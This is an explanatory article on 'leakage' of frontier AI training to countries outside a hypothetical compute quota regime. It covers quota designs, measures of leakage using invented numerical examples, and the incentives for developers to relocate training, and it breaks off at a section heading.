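# Leakage of frontier AI training to countries outside a compute quota regime

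## Compute quotas and the states outside them

A compute quota is a limit on how much computing power a developer may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers have proposed such limits since at least 2023, mostly because they fear that very capable systems will arrive before anyone knows how to control them. As of December 2026, no state or group of states has a quota regime in force.

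A compute quota, like other regulation, can bind only the developers within reach of the states that adopt it. If some states join a quota regime (the members) and others stay out (the non-members), training that the quota prevents in member states may take place in non-member states instead. Economists call the equivalent effect in climate policy carbon leakage. When a carbon price makes steel more expensive to produce in one country, some steelmaking moves to a country without the price, which offsets part of the cut in emissions. How serious the leakage of AI training would be depends partly on what the quota counts and partly on which states stay out.

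### What a quota counts

Training is the process that produces a model. Computers adjust the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until its outputs improve on some measure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. As a rough formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

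Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of that peak performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and takes about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up the capacity of different hardware.

A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time, so the threshold rises as AI advances. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run on its list in mid-2026 was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This figure is best treated as a lower bound on the frontier, because developers often don't disclose their training compute and Grok 4 came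 out in July 2025. One more year of growth at the trend rate would put the frontier near 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Quotas count computation, although the concern is what models can do, because computation is easier to control. A United Nations (2025) paper on verifying frontier AI gives three properties of large-scale computing that data and algorithms lack: it is detectable, because it fills big data centres; it is excludable, because someone can physically withhold it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm; and inspectors can measure it. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms and data improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year.

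Under a licensing system, the state forbids developers from doing frontier training without a licence and makes the quota a condition of holding one. The quota may limit the compute used in each training run or the total a developer uses in a year. A per-run limit still allows many runs just below it, while an annual limit allows a developer to use its whole quota on one very large run.

An allowance is a permit to use one unit of training compute. The regulator issues a fixed number, by auction or for free, and developers hand one back for each unit they use. If developers can also trade allowances, the system is called cap-and-trade, and the market determines which of them do the training.

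People have proposed such permits for reasons other than safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes them to reward efficiency, because the race for scale has shut out academics and small companies and raised energy use. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued compute permits in its survey of ways to spread the gains from automation. The purpose affects how much leakage matters. If a tenth of the prevented training moves abroad, a quota meant to save electricity keeps most of its value, but one meant to stop a dangerous system from existing may lose nearly all of its value if that tenth includes the dangerous run.

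### The main designs

An early example is the draft treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023. It would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed compute threshold, so it would cap single runs, without allowances or trading. They wrote it for states in general, and each party would report its large concentrations of advanced hardware to international authorities. The draft is now mainly of historical interest, although later proposals use the same basic form.

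The most detailed of these comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built by present methods to lead to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any single training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* gives a further limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the additional training that developers apply to an existing model. Grok 4 used about 500 times the 10^24 limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its efficient training, used about four times as much as the limit allows. Members would also move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities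 and track new chips from the factory onwards. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which aims to include all states and provides for pressure on those that refuse to join.

Joel Christoph's scheme is much closer to a carbon market. His February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and issue tradeable permits. The permits are risk-weighted: independent evaluators examine a developer's safeguards, and their findings set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Even with a fixed stock of permits, total training compute would therefore rise as multipliers fell, a consequence Christoph does not discuss.

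Christoph is vague about which countries would be members. He writes of "a regulator" and of coalitions that recognise one another's audits, and he would spend auction revenue on evaluation and audit capacity in poorer countries. His list of difficulties covers the definition of a high-stakes run, developers who split their work to stay under the threshold, and the danger that monitoring turns into state surveillance. It omits developers who move their training abroad, which is surprising because leakage has been one of the standing complaints about the European carbon market he takes as his model.

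The fourth design is part of *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan opens with a worldwide pause in new training runs (hardlyworking1, *Executive summary*). Training later resumes under a joint regime, and cap-and-trade begins at that stage. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, nations use cap-and-trade to hold growth to one doubling a year, and the proceeds help to pay a citizens' dividend. The cap therefore applies to total compute, whether the chips train models or serve customers.

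Plan A also restricts chips and model capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes joint control by the United States and China over the supply of new chips, the relocation of nearly all existing chips to data centres that both countries audit, and a ceiling on model capabilities that they raise together. Consumer hardware is exempt at first. If its production were on course to roughly double, the planners would consider a separate cap-and-trade system for consumer chips, a redesign that makes the chips useless for AI training, or both, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Membership begins with the United States and China and later extends to every country that has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

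None of these authors thinks adoption is close. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, and the Plan A team gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. More important for leakage, both groups would begin with a few members and add the rest later, so even a regime that ends up global would leave large countries outside it for some time. Kokotajlo now favours an even narrower start, with the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because he thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

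### Where the computing capacity is

The distribution of AI hardware gives a first indication of which countries' absence from a quota regime would matter. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. These estimates, published on October 27, 2026, are based on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China holds about 18% of AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

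An older count by a different method gives similar results. Epoch AI looked at known clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and found about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China, with small shares in Germany, Japan and France. The largest sites are even more concentrated. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that three of the more than 60 giant AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 are in China. Frontier training is the most concentrated. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes nearly all of the estimated training compute to the United States and China.

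Non-members appear to have enough hardware for leakage to matter. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that publishes the annual AI Index, puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak speed, a tenth of that capacity would perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year, enough for about forty training runs the size of Grok 4.

No country could use its whole stock of chips for a single training run. The chips are scattered across sites, many are busy answering users' requests, and a large run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them. China's sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a non-member with a tenth of the world's chips would need only a small part of them for a run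 at mid-2025 scale.

Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that the top frontier laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share is rising. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, and they also run data centres abroad. A quota that covered only training on a member's soil would miss those foreign sites, while one that applied to a company wherever it trained would cover them.

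A compute quota regime would have little point without the United States, which has most of the world's computing capacity. If China stayed out, the regime would still cover most of the hardware but would miss the only other country that now does much frontier training. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

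Sources disagree about whether countries other than the United States and China need to join. The Astral Codex Ten post treats their accession as a courtesy, on the ground that none of them can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues think that an American–Chinese deal without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached the frontier. Past training runs support the first view, but the rest of the world together has more AI compute than China, which supports the second. Taiwan trains little AI, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan's absence would weaken any control that works through the hardware supply.

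### An invented example

Some invented numbers will help keep later arguments concrete. One unit stands for 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

Four licensed developers work in the member states. Without a quota, each would use 10 units of training compute a year, for a total of 40. The quota limits each developer to 6 units a year, which reduces the total by 16, to 24. Developers in non-member states would together use 8 units a year without the quota. World training compute is therefore 48 units a year without the quota, and 32 with it if use in non-member states stays the same.

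| Units per year | Without the quota | With the quota, if non-members do not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Four licensed developers | 40 | 24 |
| Non-members | 8 | 8 |
| World | 48 | 32 |

The non-members' 8 units are a sixth of the world total, or about 17%. That share is between China's actual share of AI compute (10%) and that of all countries other than the United States combined (28%), although the actual figures cover every use of AI chips and the example covers only training.

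With the same numbers, a quota's effect depends on its form. An annual limit of 6 units allows one run the size of Grok 4, with one unit left over. If allowances are tradeable, the regulator issues 24, and one developer can buy 4 from another and train with its full 10, which leaves the seller with 2 and the total at 24. With Christoph's risk weights, a developer with a multiplier of 0.75 could use 6 allowances for 8 units of training. If the limit of 6 applied to each run instead of each year, every developer could do two runs of 5 units, and the members' total would stay at 40. On this scale, MIRI's limit is a hundredth of a unit per run.

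## What counts as leakage and how to measure it

Climate policy supplies the standard definition. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, defines carbon leakage as a ratio: the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. For training compute, the ratio becomes:

leakage rate = increase in training outside the regime that the quota causes ÷ reduction in training inside the regime that the quota causes

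In the invented example, the quota cuts the licensed developers' training by 16 units a year. If developers in non-member states respond by raising theirs from 8 units to 12, leakage is 4 units and the leakage rate is 4/16, or 25%. World training then falls to 36 units instead of 32.

At a rate of 100%, the quota would move training elsewhere without reducing the world total. At a rate above 100%, action in one region would raise the world total, as the IPCC notes for carbon. In the example, non-members would have to triple their training, to 24 units, just to reach 100%.

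European Union law has a narrower definition. Under the regulation behind the EU's carbon border charge (available on EUR-Lex), leakage occurs when the cost of climate policy leads businesses to transfer production to other countries, or leads imports from those countries to replace goods that caused fewer emissions. The AI equivalents would be a developer in a member country moving a training run abroad, and a foreign developer training more because it gains customers from restricted rivals. Bornstein and Bedi raise the first kind when they object that a proposed electricity tax on data centres would encourage companies to relocate.

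The IPCC ratio counts both forms and any other increase the policy causes. This breadth suits a quota meant for safety, because a developer's motive, whether cost or something else, doesn't change how dangerous its model is.

### The unobserved baseline

The word "causes" is the difficult part of the formula. The IPCC's 2014 definition, reproduced in IPBES's glossary entry *leakage effect*, measures the reduction "relative to a baseline", meaning what would have happened without the policy. The International Energy Agency's definition, quoted in CEESE's *Carbon leakage*, also counts only changes that result from the policy. Nobody can observe the baseline once the policy is in force. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* points out that production also moves for unrelated reasons, such as growing demand in another region.

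Fast growth makes the problem much worse for AI than for steel. Suppose members used 30 units and non-members used 6 in the year before the quota, and both were growing by a third a year.

| Units per year | Year before | Quota year, if there were no quota | Quota year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| Non-members | 6 | 8 | 12 |

A comparison with the year before shows a rise of 6 outside the regime and a fall of 6 inside it. This implies a leakage rate of 100%, which makes the quota look useless, but the true rate is 25%. If training grew nearly as fast as real frontier runs, which grow fivefold a year, members could train more than the year before even under a strict quota, and the comparison would show no reduction to divide by.

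An analyst could estimate the baseline by extending the earlier trend or by using the chip orders and building permits that non-members had before the quota was announced. Both methods have weaknesses. AI spending often departs from its trend, and developers who expect a quota may rush to complete large training runs before it starts, which inflates the last year of the trend. Resources for the Future describes a similar effect among oil and coal producers, who may extract more when they expect strict climate policy later.

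Carbon leakage is still hard to measure, even though researchers have far more data on it than on leakage of AI training. *Analysis of the competitive situation and the carbon leakage risk* (Thie, Görlach and colleagues, 2026), a review for the German Environment Agency, found that statistical estimates of past leakage vary greatly with the method, the data and the period. Those estimates draw on whole industries, whereas frontier training involves perhaps a dozen developers, so one company's decision could change the result substantially.

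The estimate also depends on how long after the quota starts the analyst measures leakage. Thie and colleagues distinguish operational leakage, where firms shift output between existing plants, from investment leakage, where they build the next plant elsewhere. In its first months, a compute quota could cause only operational leakage, as training moves to chips that non-members already own. Investment leakage takes longer because firms have to build new data centres, although these are faster to build than heavy industrial plants. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about 4 months for the fastest frontier data centre built so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. A leakage rate measured after six months would probably be too low because it would miss data centres still under construction.

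People with a stake in the leakage estimate will argue over the baseline. Restricted developers gain from a low baseline, which makes leakage look high, while a regulator defending the quota gains from a high one. Resources for the Future warns that people can use vague claims of leakage to justify many interventions, including plain protectionism. Fear of leakage can also prevent a policy from being adopted, as Moore (2026) observes of carbon pricing in *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*. Members would do well to agree on a method before the quota begins.

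### What leakage is not

If a licensed developer in a member state secretly trains beyond its quota, it breaches the rules, but this affects the leakage rate only by shrinking the denominator, which is the reduction in training inside the regime. With 2 hidden units, the true reduction is 14 units instead of 16, and the rate rises from 25% to 4/14, or 29%, although nothing has changed abroad. Better inspection in member states would address the breach but not the 4 units outside.

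Growth abroad that would have happened without the quota belongs to the baseline. In the example, this includes the non-members' first 8 units. Those units still matter because they could include a dangerous run. A regime with zero leakage can therefore fail to prevent a dangerous system because it never covered the developer who built it.

Stealing model weights (a model's trained parameters) spreads capability without training. If spies copy a model that a member's developer trained with 10 units of compute, a non-member acquires a frontier model with almost no computation, and the leakage rate does not change. The rate also stays the same when a developer sells access to an existing model over the internet or publishes its weights for anyone to download. But if a foreign developer trains a downloaded model further, that additional training takes place outside the regime, and it is leakage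 if it would not have happened without the quota.

### Hard cases

A company from a member state might rent chips in a non-member state and train there. If the quota covers only training in member states, this is leakage when the quota prompted the move. If the quota covers members' companies wherever they train, the run counts against the company's quota, and hiding it would be a breach. "Outside" therefore has to mean outside the quota's legal reach, which may differ from members' borders.

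In the reverse case, non-members use chips inside the coalition by remote access, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries about in a post on countries that stay out of its proposed agreement. A quota that licensed only domestic companies would not cover such a run, even though the chips were in a member state, unless it also bound the owners of data centres.

A quota can cover every company that a licensed developer controls, including foreign subsidiaries, but control is a matter of degree. A developer could hold 40% of a foreign venture and supply most of its know-how. Staff can also leave and start again abroad. The MIRI team would address this with duties not to assist banned research that bind people and firms wherever they go. A researcher's emigration is not itself leakage, since she takes no compute with her, but any extra training that her new employer does as a result of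 the quota would be.

A non-member that speeds up training for military reasons is even harder to classify. Its government may have planned the programme years earlier, in which case the training belongs to the baseline. Or it may have sped up because the quota slowed its rivals and gave it a chance to overtake them. This second case counts as leakage under the IPCC ratio, because the quota caused it, but not under the EU's definition, because the motive wasn't cost. The two cases are very hard to tell apart from outside, since governments seldom publish their reasons and most would have several.

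A non-member might have its own cap. Thie and colleagues show that carbon leakage into a country with a strict and binding emissions target adds nothing to world emissions, because that country must offset each extra tonne elsewhere in its economy. A binding national cap on total training would have the same effect, because a run that arrived from abroad would displace other runs. The country's total would stay at 8 units, so measured leakage would be zero. But one large run might have replaced several small ones, and a measure of total compute would not show that change.

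### Sums and maximums

A leakage rate is informative in climate policy because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 25 as a result, the leakage rate is 25% and three-quarters of the benefit remains.

Ten training runs of 1 unit of compute each do not produce the same model as one run of 10 units. Some of the risks that motivate quotas, such as a system that its developers cannot control, depend mainly on the most capable system in the world. For these risks, the size of the largest training run matters more than the total compute used across all runs.

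Suppose that in the example, without the quota, each licensed developer puts all 10 of its units into one run, and the largest run outside the regime is 5 units. With the quota, the largest run inside falls to 6 units and the largest outside rises to 7.

| Units | Without the quota | With the quota and leakage |
|---|---|---|
| World total per year | 48 | 36 |
| Largest run in member states | 10 | 6 |
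| Largest run in non-member states | 5 | 7 |
| Largest run anywhere | 10 | 7 |

The leakage rate is still only 25%, but the world's largest run now takes place in a non-member state. The quota has reduced the size of the largest run from 10 units to 7, but it has also left the members' inspectors without access to it. Whether this is an improvement depends on how careful the foreign developer is.

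Economists have studied this problem since Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good need not equal the sum of individual contributions. It can equal the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule), as when each person maintains one link of a chain, or the largest (the best-shot rule). If each state's contribution is its own restraint, protection against a single dangerous system follows the weakest-link rule. The least restrained state sets the level of protection for everyone, and further cuts by other states cannot make up for it, whereas with carbon emissions they can.

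The harm from widespread misuse of fairly ordinary models, by contrast, depends roughly on the sum, because it grows with the number of developers and users.

### Three measures

A regulator could measure leakage in compute, capability or time. As a precedent for using more than one measure, a UK government report on the European carbon market calculates "output leakage", for production that moves abroad, separately from "carbon leakage", for the emissions that move with it. The two differ when foreign plants are cleaner or dirtier than domestic ones. Measures of compute and capability could differ too, because a unit of compute may yield more or less capability depending on who uses it.

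**Compute** is the measure used in the formula. It suits quotas meant to limit totals, such as electricity use or the overall growth of AI. It is the easiest of the three measures to estimate but a poor guide to danger. The table gives Epoch AI's compute figures for three models from the summer of 2025, along with their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

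| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July) | Alibaba (China) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |

GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. The Qwen model used about a hundredth and scored 2 points lower, which is within the margin of error. In the example's units, the Qwen run comes to a twentieth of a unit, which a regulator watching totals would hardly notice.

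**Capability** is a suitable measure when the quota aims to keep the most dangerous systems from existing, or to keep them where members can supervise them. Leakage is then how much more capable the best model outside the regime becomes because of the quota. Public tests can compare released models, but they miss the secret military project that members might worry about most. Finke considers limiting capabilities directly, which would avoid the need for a proxy, but notes that nobody yet has a specification that would withstand gaming.

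The size of a capability gap also depends heavily on the unit. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. These figures need not conflict. On Epoch AI's index in December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and GPT-5.2 about 152, a difference of 5%. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the same gap equalled about six months of progress. The percentage means little because the index has no natural zero.

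**Time** is the right measure if the quota's purpose is delay, as in the MIRI proposal and Plan A. It is how much later the first dangerous system arrives, anywhere, than it would have without the quota. Finke, for example, recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out when limits can safely rise. Such an agreement should be judged by whether an outsider reaches the dangerous level within the five years.

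Some further invented numbers show that time and the leakage rate are only loosely related. Suppose that training runs become dangerous at 50 units and that, without the quota, the largest run grows fivefold a year from 10 units, reaching 50 in 12 months. With the quota, runs in member states stay at 6 units, so the first dangerous run takes place outside them. The number of months until that run is 12 × ln(50 ÷ starting size) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

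| Growth of the largest run outside | No leakage (starts at 5 units) | With leakage (starts at 7 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 17 months | 15 months |
| Twofold a year | 40 months | 34 months |

With a first-year leakage rate of 25%, the quota gains less than three months if outsiders grow fivefold a year and 22 months if they only double each year. Outsiders' sustained growth rate matters much more than the size of their jump when the quota starts, and that growth rate probably depends mainly on their supply of chips. The calculation holds the dangerous level at 50 units, although better algorithms would lower it every year for both outsiders and members.

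Converting a capability gap into time is no more stable. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 index points, or four months. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would have been nearly seven months. When progress speeds up, members' lead can therefore shrink when measured in months even if it stays the same in points.

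### Whether one outside project undoes the regime

The MIRI team expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, so it argues that a single reckless project in a non-member state can undo the benefit of all the members' restraint. Partial membership may make things worse, because careful developers slow down while careless ones carry on. Finke describes how a country outside the agreement might catch up even if every NATO state and China had signed. A country that was well behind acquires enough chips to train at the agreed limit, which puts it roughly level with the leaders. A fixed limit helps it catch up because the leaders can't train beyond that limit.

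The same MIRI team nevertheless concludes that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". It expects a coalition that controls the chip supply to slow outsiders down and detect dangerous projects more often. Delay also helps if safety research advances in the meantime, and fewer very large training runs mean fewer chances for something to go wrong.

To put numbers on that last argument, suppose that only runs of 7 units or more are dangerous, and that each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the quota there are four such runs a year, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. With the quota and leakage there is one such run, and the chance is 2%. The quota has removed about three-quarters of the risk, even though the frontier has moved abroad. But if the foreign developer's carelessness makes its run four times as likely to cause a catastrophe,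 the chance is 8%, and the quota no longer reduces the risk.

So the disagreement depends partly on how much more dangerous an outside run would be than the runs it replaces, and there is no good evidence on this. It also depends on whether any run is survivable. Someone who thinks the first system above a certain level will almost certainly be fatal will care only about when it arrives, while someone who thinks each large run carries a modest risk will also care how many runs there are, and will accept a fair amount of leakage.

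Nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and this uncertainty may weaken countries' restraint. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports experiments in which groups had to reach a contribution threshold of uncertain size. Uncertainty did not affect contributions when success depended on the group's total. It was particularly harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody could make up for one low contributor, although non-binding pledges improved the groups' chances. These results come from small laboratory groups and may not carry over to governments deciding on military technology. Still, a quota meant to prevent even a single dangerous system would put its members under the weakest-link rule, since the others could not make up for one country that built it.

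## How a quota could move training abroad

Writers on AI policy often warn that limiting or taxing AI in one country will send the work to another. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) expect a tax on data centres to push companies towards American states or other countries with lower rates, and to change where they train and run models. They add that a company that stays may also fall behind its foreign competitors, because higher costs leave it less to spend on research. They suggest that countries adopt such taxes together, or tax the consumption of AI services, which is harder to relocate.

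There is little evidence that firms would move training abroad to escape a quota. One version of the claim rests on a working paper about robot taxes, with no data on AI companies or data centres that relocated. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments and companies to weigh regulatory arbitrage (companies choosing the most lenient regulator) against the costs of incompatible national rules, but draws his examples from privacy law, competition policy, intellectual property and cloud computing. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists offshored research among the ways non-members could undermine its agreement, but does not estimate how much there would be. Researchers have measured relocation only in related cases, such as factories under carbon prices and cryptocurrency miners after national bans.

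A quota without tradeable allowances gives a developer that badly wants a larger training run a stronger reason to leave than a tax does. The developer can pay a tax and train as much as it likes, so staying never costs it more than the tax, but it cannot pay to exceed the quota at home.

### The argument in steps

For a quota, the relocation argument needs four premises, and each is open to challenge.

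1. The quota binds, meaning that the developer would train more without it. Some developers might not. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, and Elon Musk all called for slower frontier development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that rushing causes delays of its own: failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release cost OpenAI weeks to months. Still, a developer can want everyone to slow down and yet refuse to slow down alone.

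2. The larger run is worth more to the developer than the move costs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this premise, since it attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training compute and only modestly to better methods. But the analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A restricted developer could also put its effort into efficiency, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

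3. A host country has enough chips and electric power. Non-members' chips are mostly scattered and busy, and a new site takes at least several months to build. The host would also need suppliers willing to sell it chips.

4. The developer can use or sell the result. Members can refuse to let the model into their markets, which probably include most of the developer's paying customers. This objection has less force if the developer wants the model mainly to speed up its own research, and none if the customer is the host's military.

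The argument also has an unstated fifth premise, that the quota covers only training inside member countries. If it also covered training abroad by member countries' companies, a developer could escape it only by ceasing to be one of those companies, and even then its investors and staff might remain bound.

### When a developer would move

The choice can be written as a condition. A developer moves if:

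gain from the larger run > cost of moving + cost of delay + (chance of exclusion × revenue at stake)

The gain is the extra profit the developer would make from the larger model, compared with its best option at home, including buying allowances. The cost of delay is what it loses while the foreign site is being built. Exclusion means that member states bar the developer from selling to their customers.

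The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer would gain $6 billion by training abroad, but moving would cost $1 billion and the delay another $2 billion. With no threat of exclusion, the developer comes out $3 billion ahead and moves. If exclusion would lose it $20 billion in revenue, a 15% chance of exclusion has an expected cost of $3 billion, which cancels the advantage.

| Case ($ billion) | Gain | Moving and delay | Revenue at stake | Chance of exclusion that deters |
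|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Fewer customers in member states | 6 | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| More customers in member states | 6 | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Foreign site takes longer to build | 6 | 5 | 20 | 5% |
| Larger gain | 12 | 3 | 20 | 45% |
| Smaller gain | 3 | 3 | 20 | 0% |
| Very large gain | 30 | 3 | 20 | None is enough |

A fairly small chance of exclusion from member states' markets can therefore keep an established company with many customers there from moving its training abroad, but it does not deter a start-up or state laboratory with no customers there. A host government can raise the chance of exclusion needed to deter a move by paying some of the costs. If it covers the $1 billion of moving costs in the starting case, the required chance rises from 15% to 20%.

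The gain is the hardest term to estimate. If a developer expects the next large run to produce systems that can do most human work, it may value the run at far more than its current revenue. In that case, even guaranteed exclusion would not stop it from moving the run abroad. The condition also assumes that the developer cares only about the average outcome. A cautious board would give extra weight to a possible $20 billion loss, so a smaller chance of that loss would deter it.

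Relocation is a yes-or-no decision, so firms respond to policy abruptly. Faivre and Cen note that a small tax change can cause a large adjustment when firms face this kind of threshold. Under a quota, several similar developers might all stay as the limit tightens from 8 units to 7, then all leave when it reaches 6.

When one developer leaves, the effect depends on what happens to its quota. In the running example, four licensed developers each want to train with 10 units, but each is allowed only 6.

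| Units per year | Members | Non-members | World | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 24 | 8 | 32 | 0% |
| One developer trains 4 extra units abroad | 24 | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| It moves all 10 units and its quota lapses | 18 | 18 | 36 | 45% |
| It moves all 10 units and others buy its allowances | 24 | 18 | 42 | 63% |

When a developer moves its training abroad, trading makes the world total higher, because the remaining developers use the allowances it no longer needs. A regulator could prevent this by cancelling those allowances. The two middle rows have the same world total but very different leakage rates, because training that moves abroad also counts as a reduction inside the regime.

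### Leakage without relocation

Training outside the quota regime can also grow without any licensed developer moving abroad. The most familiar route is through customers switching to foreign suppliers, as when a carbon price leads them to buy cheaper steel from abroad. A training quota would cause this switch more through quality than price. Members' models would improve more slowly, foreign models would catch up, and some customers and investors would move to foreign developers. The MIRI team expects less careful foreign firms to undercut members' firms, which would then lobby their governments against joining.

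Some evidence suggests that customers switch easily. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that its usage was concentrated among models near the frontier but increasingly spread across companies. The effective number of companies whose models were used, a measure that gives more weight to popular companies, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter activity in July 2026, against 33% for American developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain.

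But OpenRouter data probably overstate how easily users switch, because people use the service to move between models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most users of Anthropic's Claude models don't go through it. The developer of an open-weight model may also earn nothing when another company runs the model. Serving new customers also takes computing power, so a foreign developer that is short of chips might at first have less left for training.

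A quota could also move training abroad by lowering the price of chips. When some countries burn less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if a quota reduced members' demand for AI chips, non-members could buy more of them. But members' companies also use chips to serve their customers, and a quota on training would not limit that use.

Suppose, for illustration, that the quota frees chips that could do 10 units of training a year, and the price of chips falls until the surplus is gone. Chipmakers cut their output by the equivalent of 3 units, companies in member states buy 6 to serve users, and non-member developers buy 1 for training. Leakage by this route is then 10%. A cap on all AI computing, such as Plan A's, would prevent companies in member states from buying those 6 units, so the price would fall further. If chipmakers' cuts and non-member purchases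 stayed in the same 3-to-1 ratio, non-member developers would buy 2.5 units, and leakage would be 25%.

For training to move abroad, non-members also have to be allowed to buy the chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026. Under such limits, lower chip prices would help China much less than they would help a non-member that can buy freely.

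Researchers may also leave, a risk with no close counterpart in carbon policy. The MIRI team argues that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of emigrants would give a non-member country disproportionate capability. At present, researchers mostly move to American laboratories. According to Epoch AI, early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

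Whether a quota would reverse this flow depends on what it counts. AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, not on the final training run. A limit on the largest runs would not affect most researchers' daily work, but an annual limit on all training would restrict their experiments and give them more reason to leave.

Rival governments may respond too. In climate policy, a government may cut its own emissions less when others cut theirs, because it already benefits from their cuts. In AI, a government may see others' restraint as a chance to overtake them. In the MIRI team's worst case, a state believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it and races to do so, which tempts other states to abandon the agreement and race as well.

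Public statements from September 2026 show little trust between the United States and China. The Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw both the American calls to slow down and the refusals to do so as attempts to contain China. A government that takes this view of a quota is unlikely to adopt a matching one. Still, these statements were reactions to proposals and speeches, and governments might behave differently if a quota slowed American companies.

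### Reverse leakage

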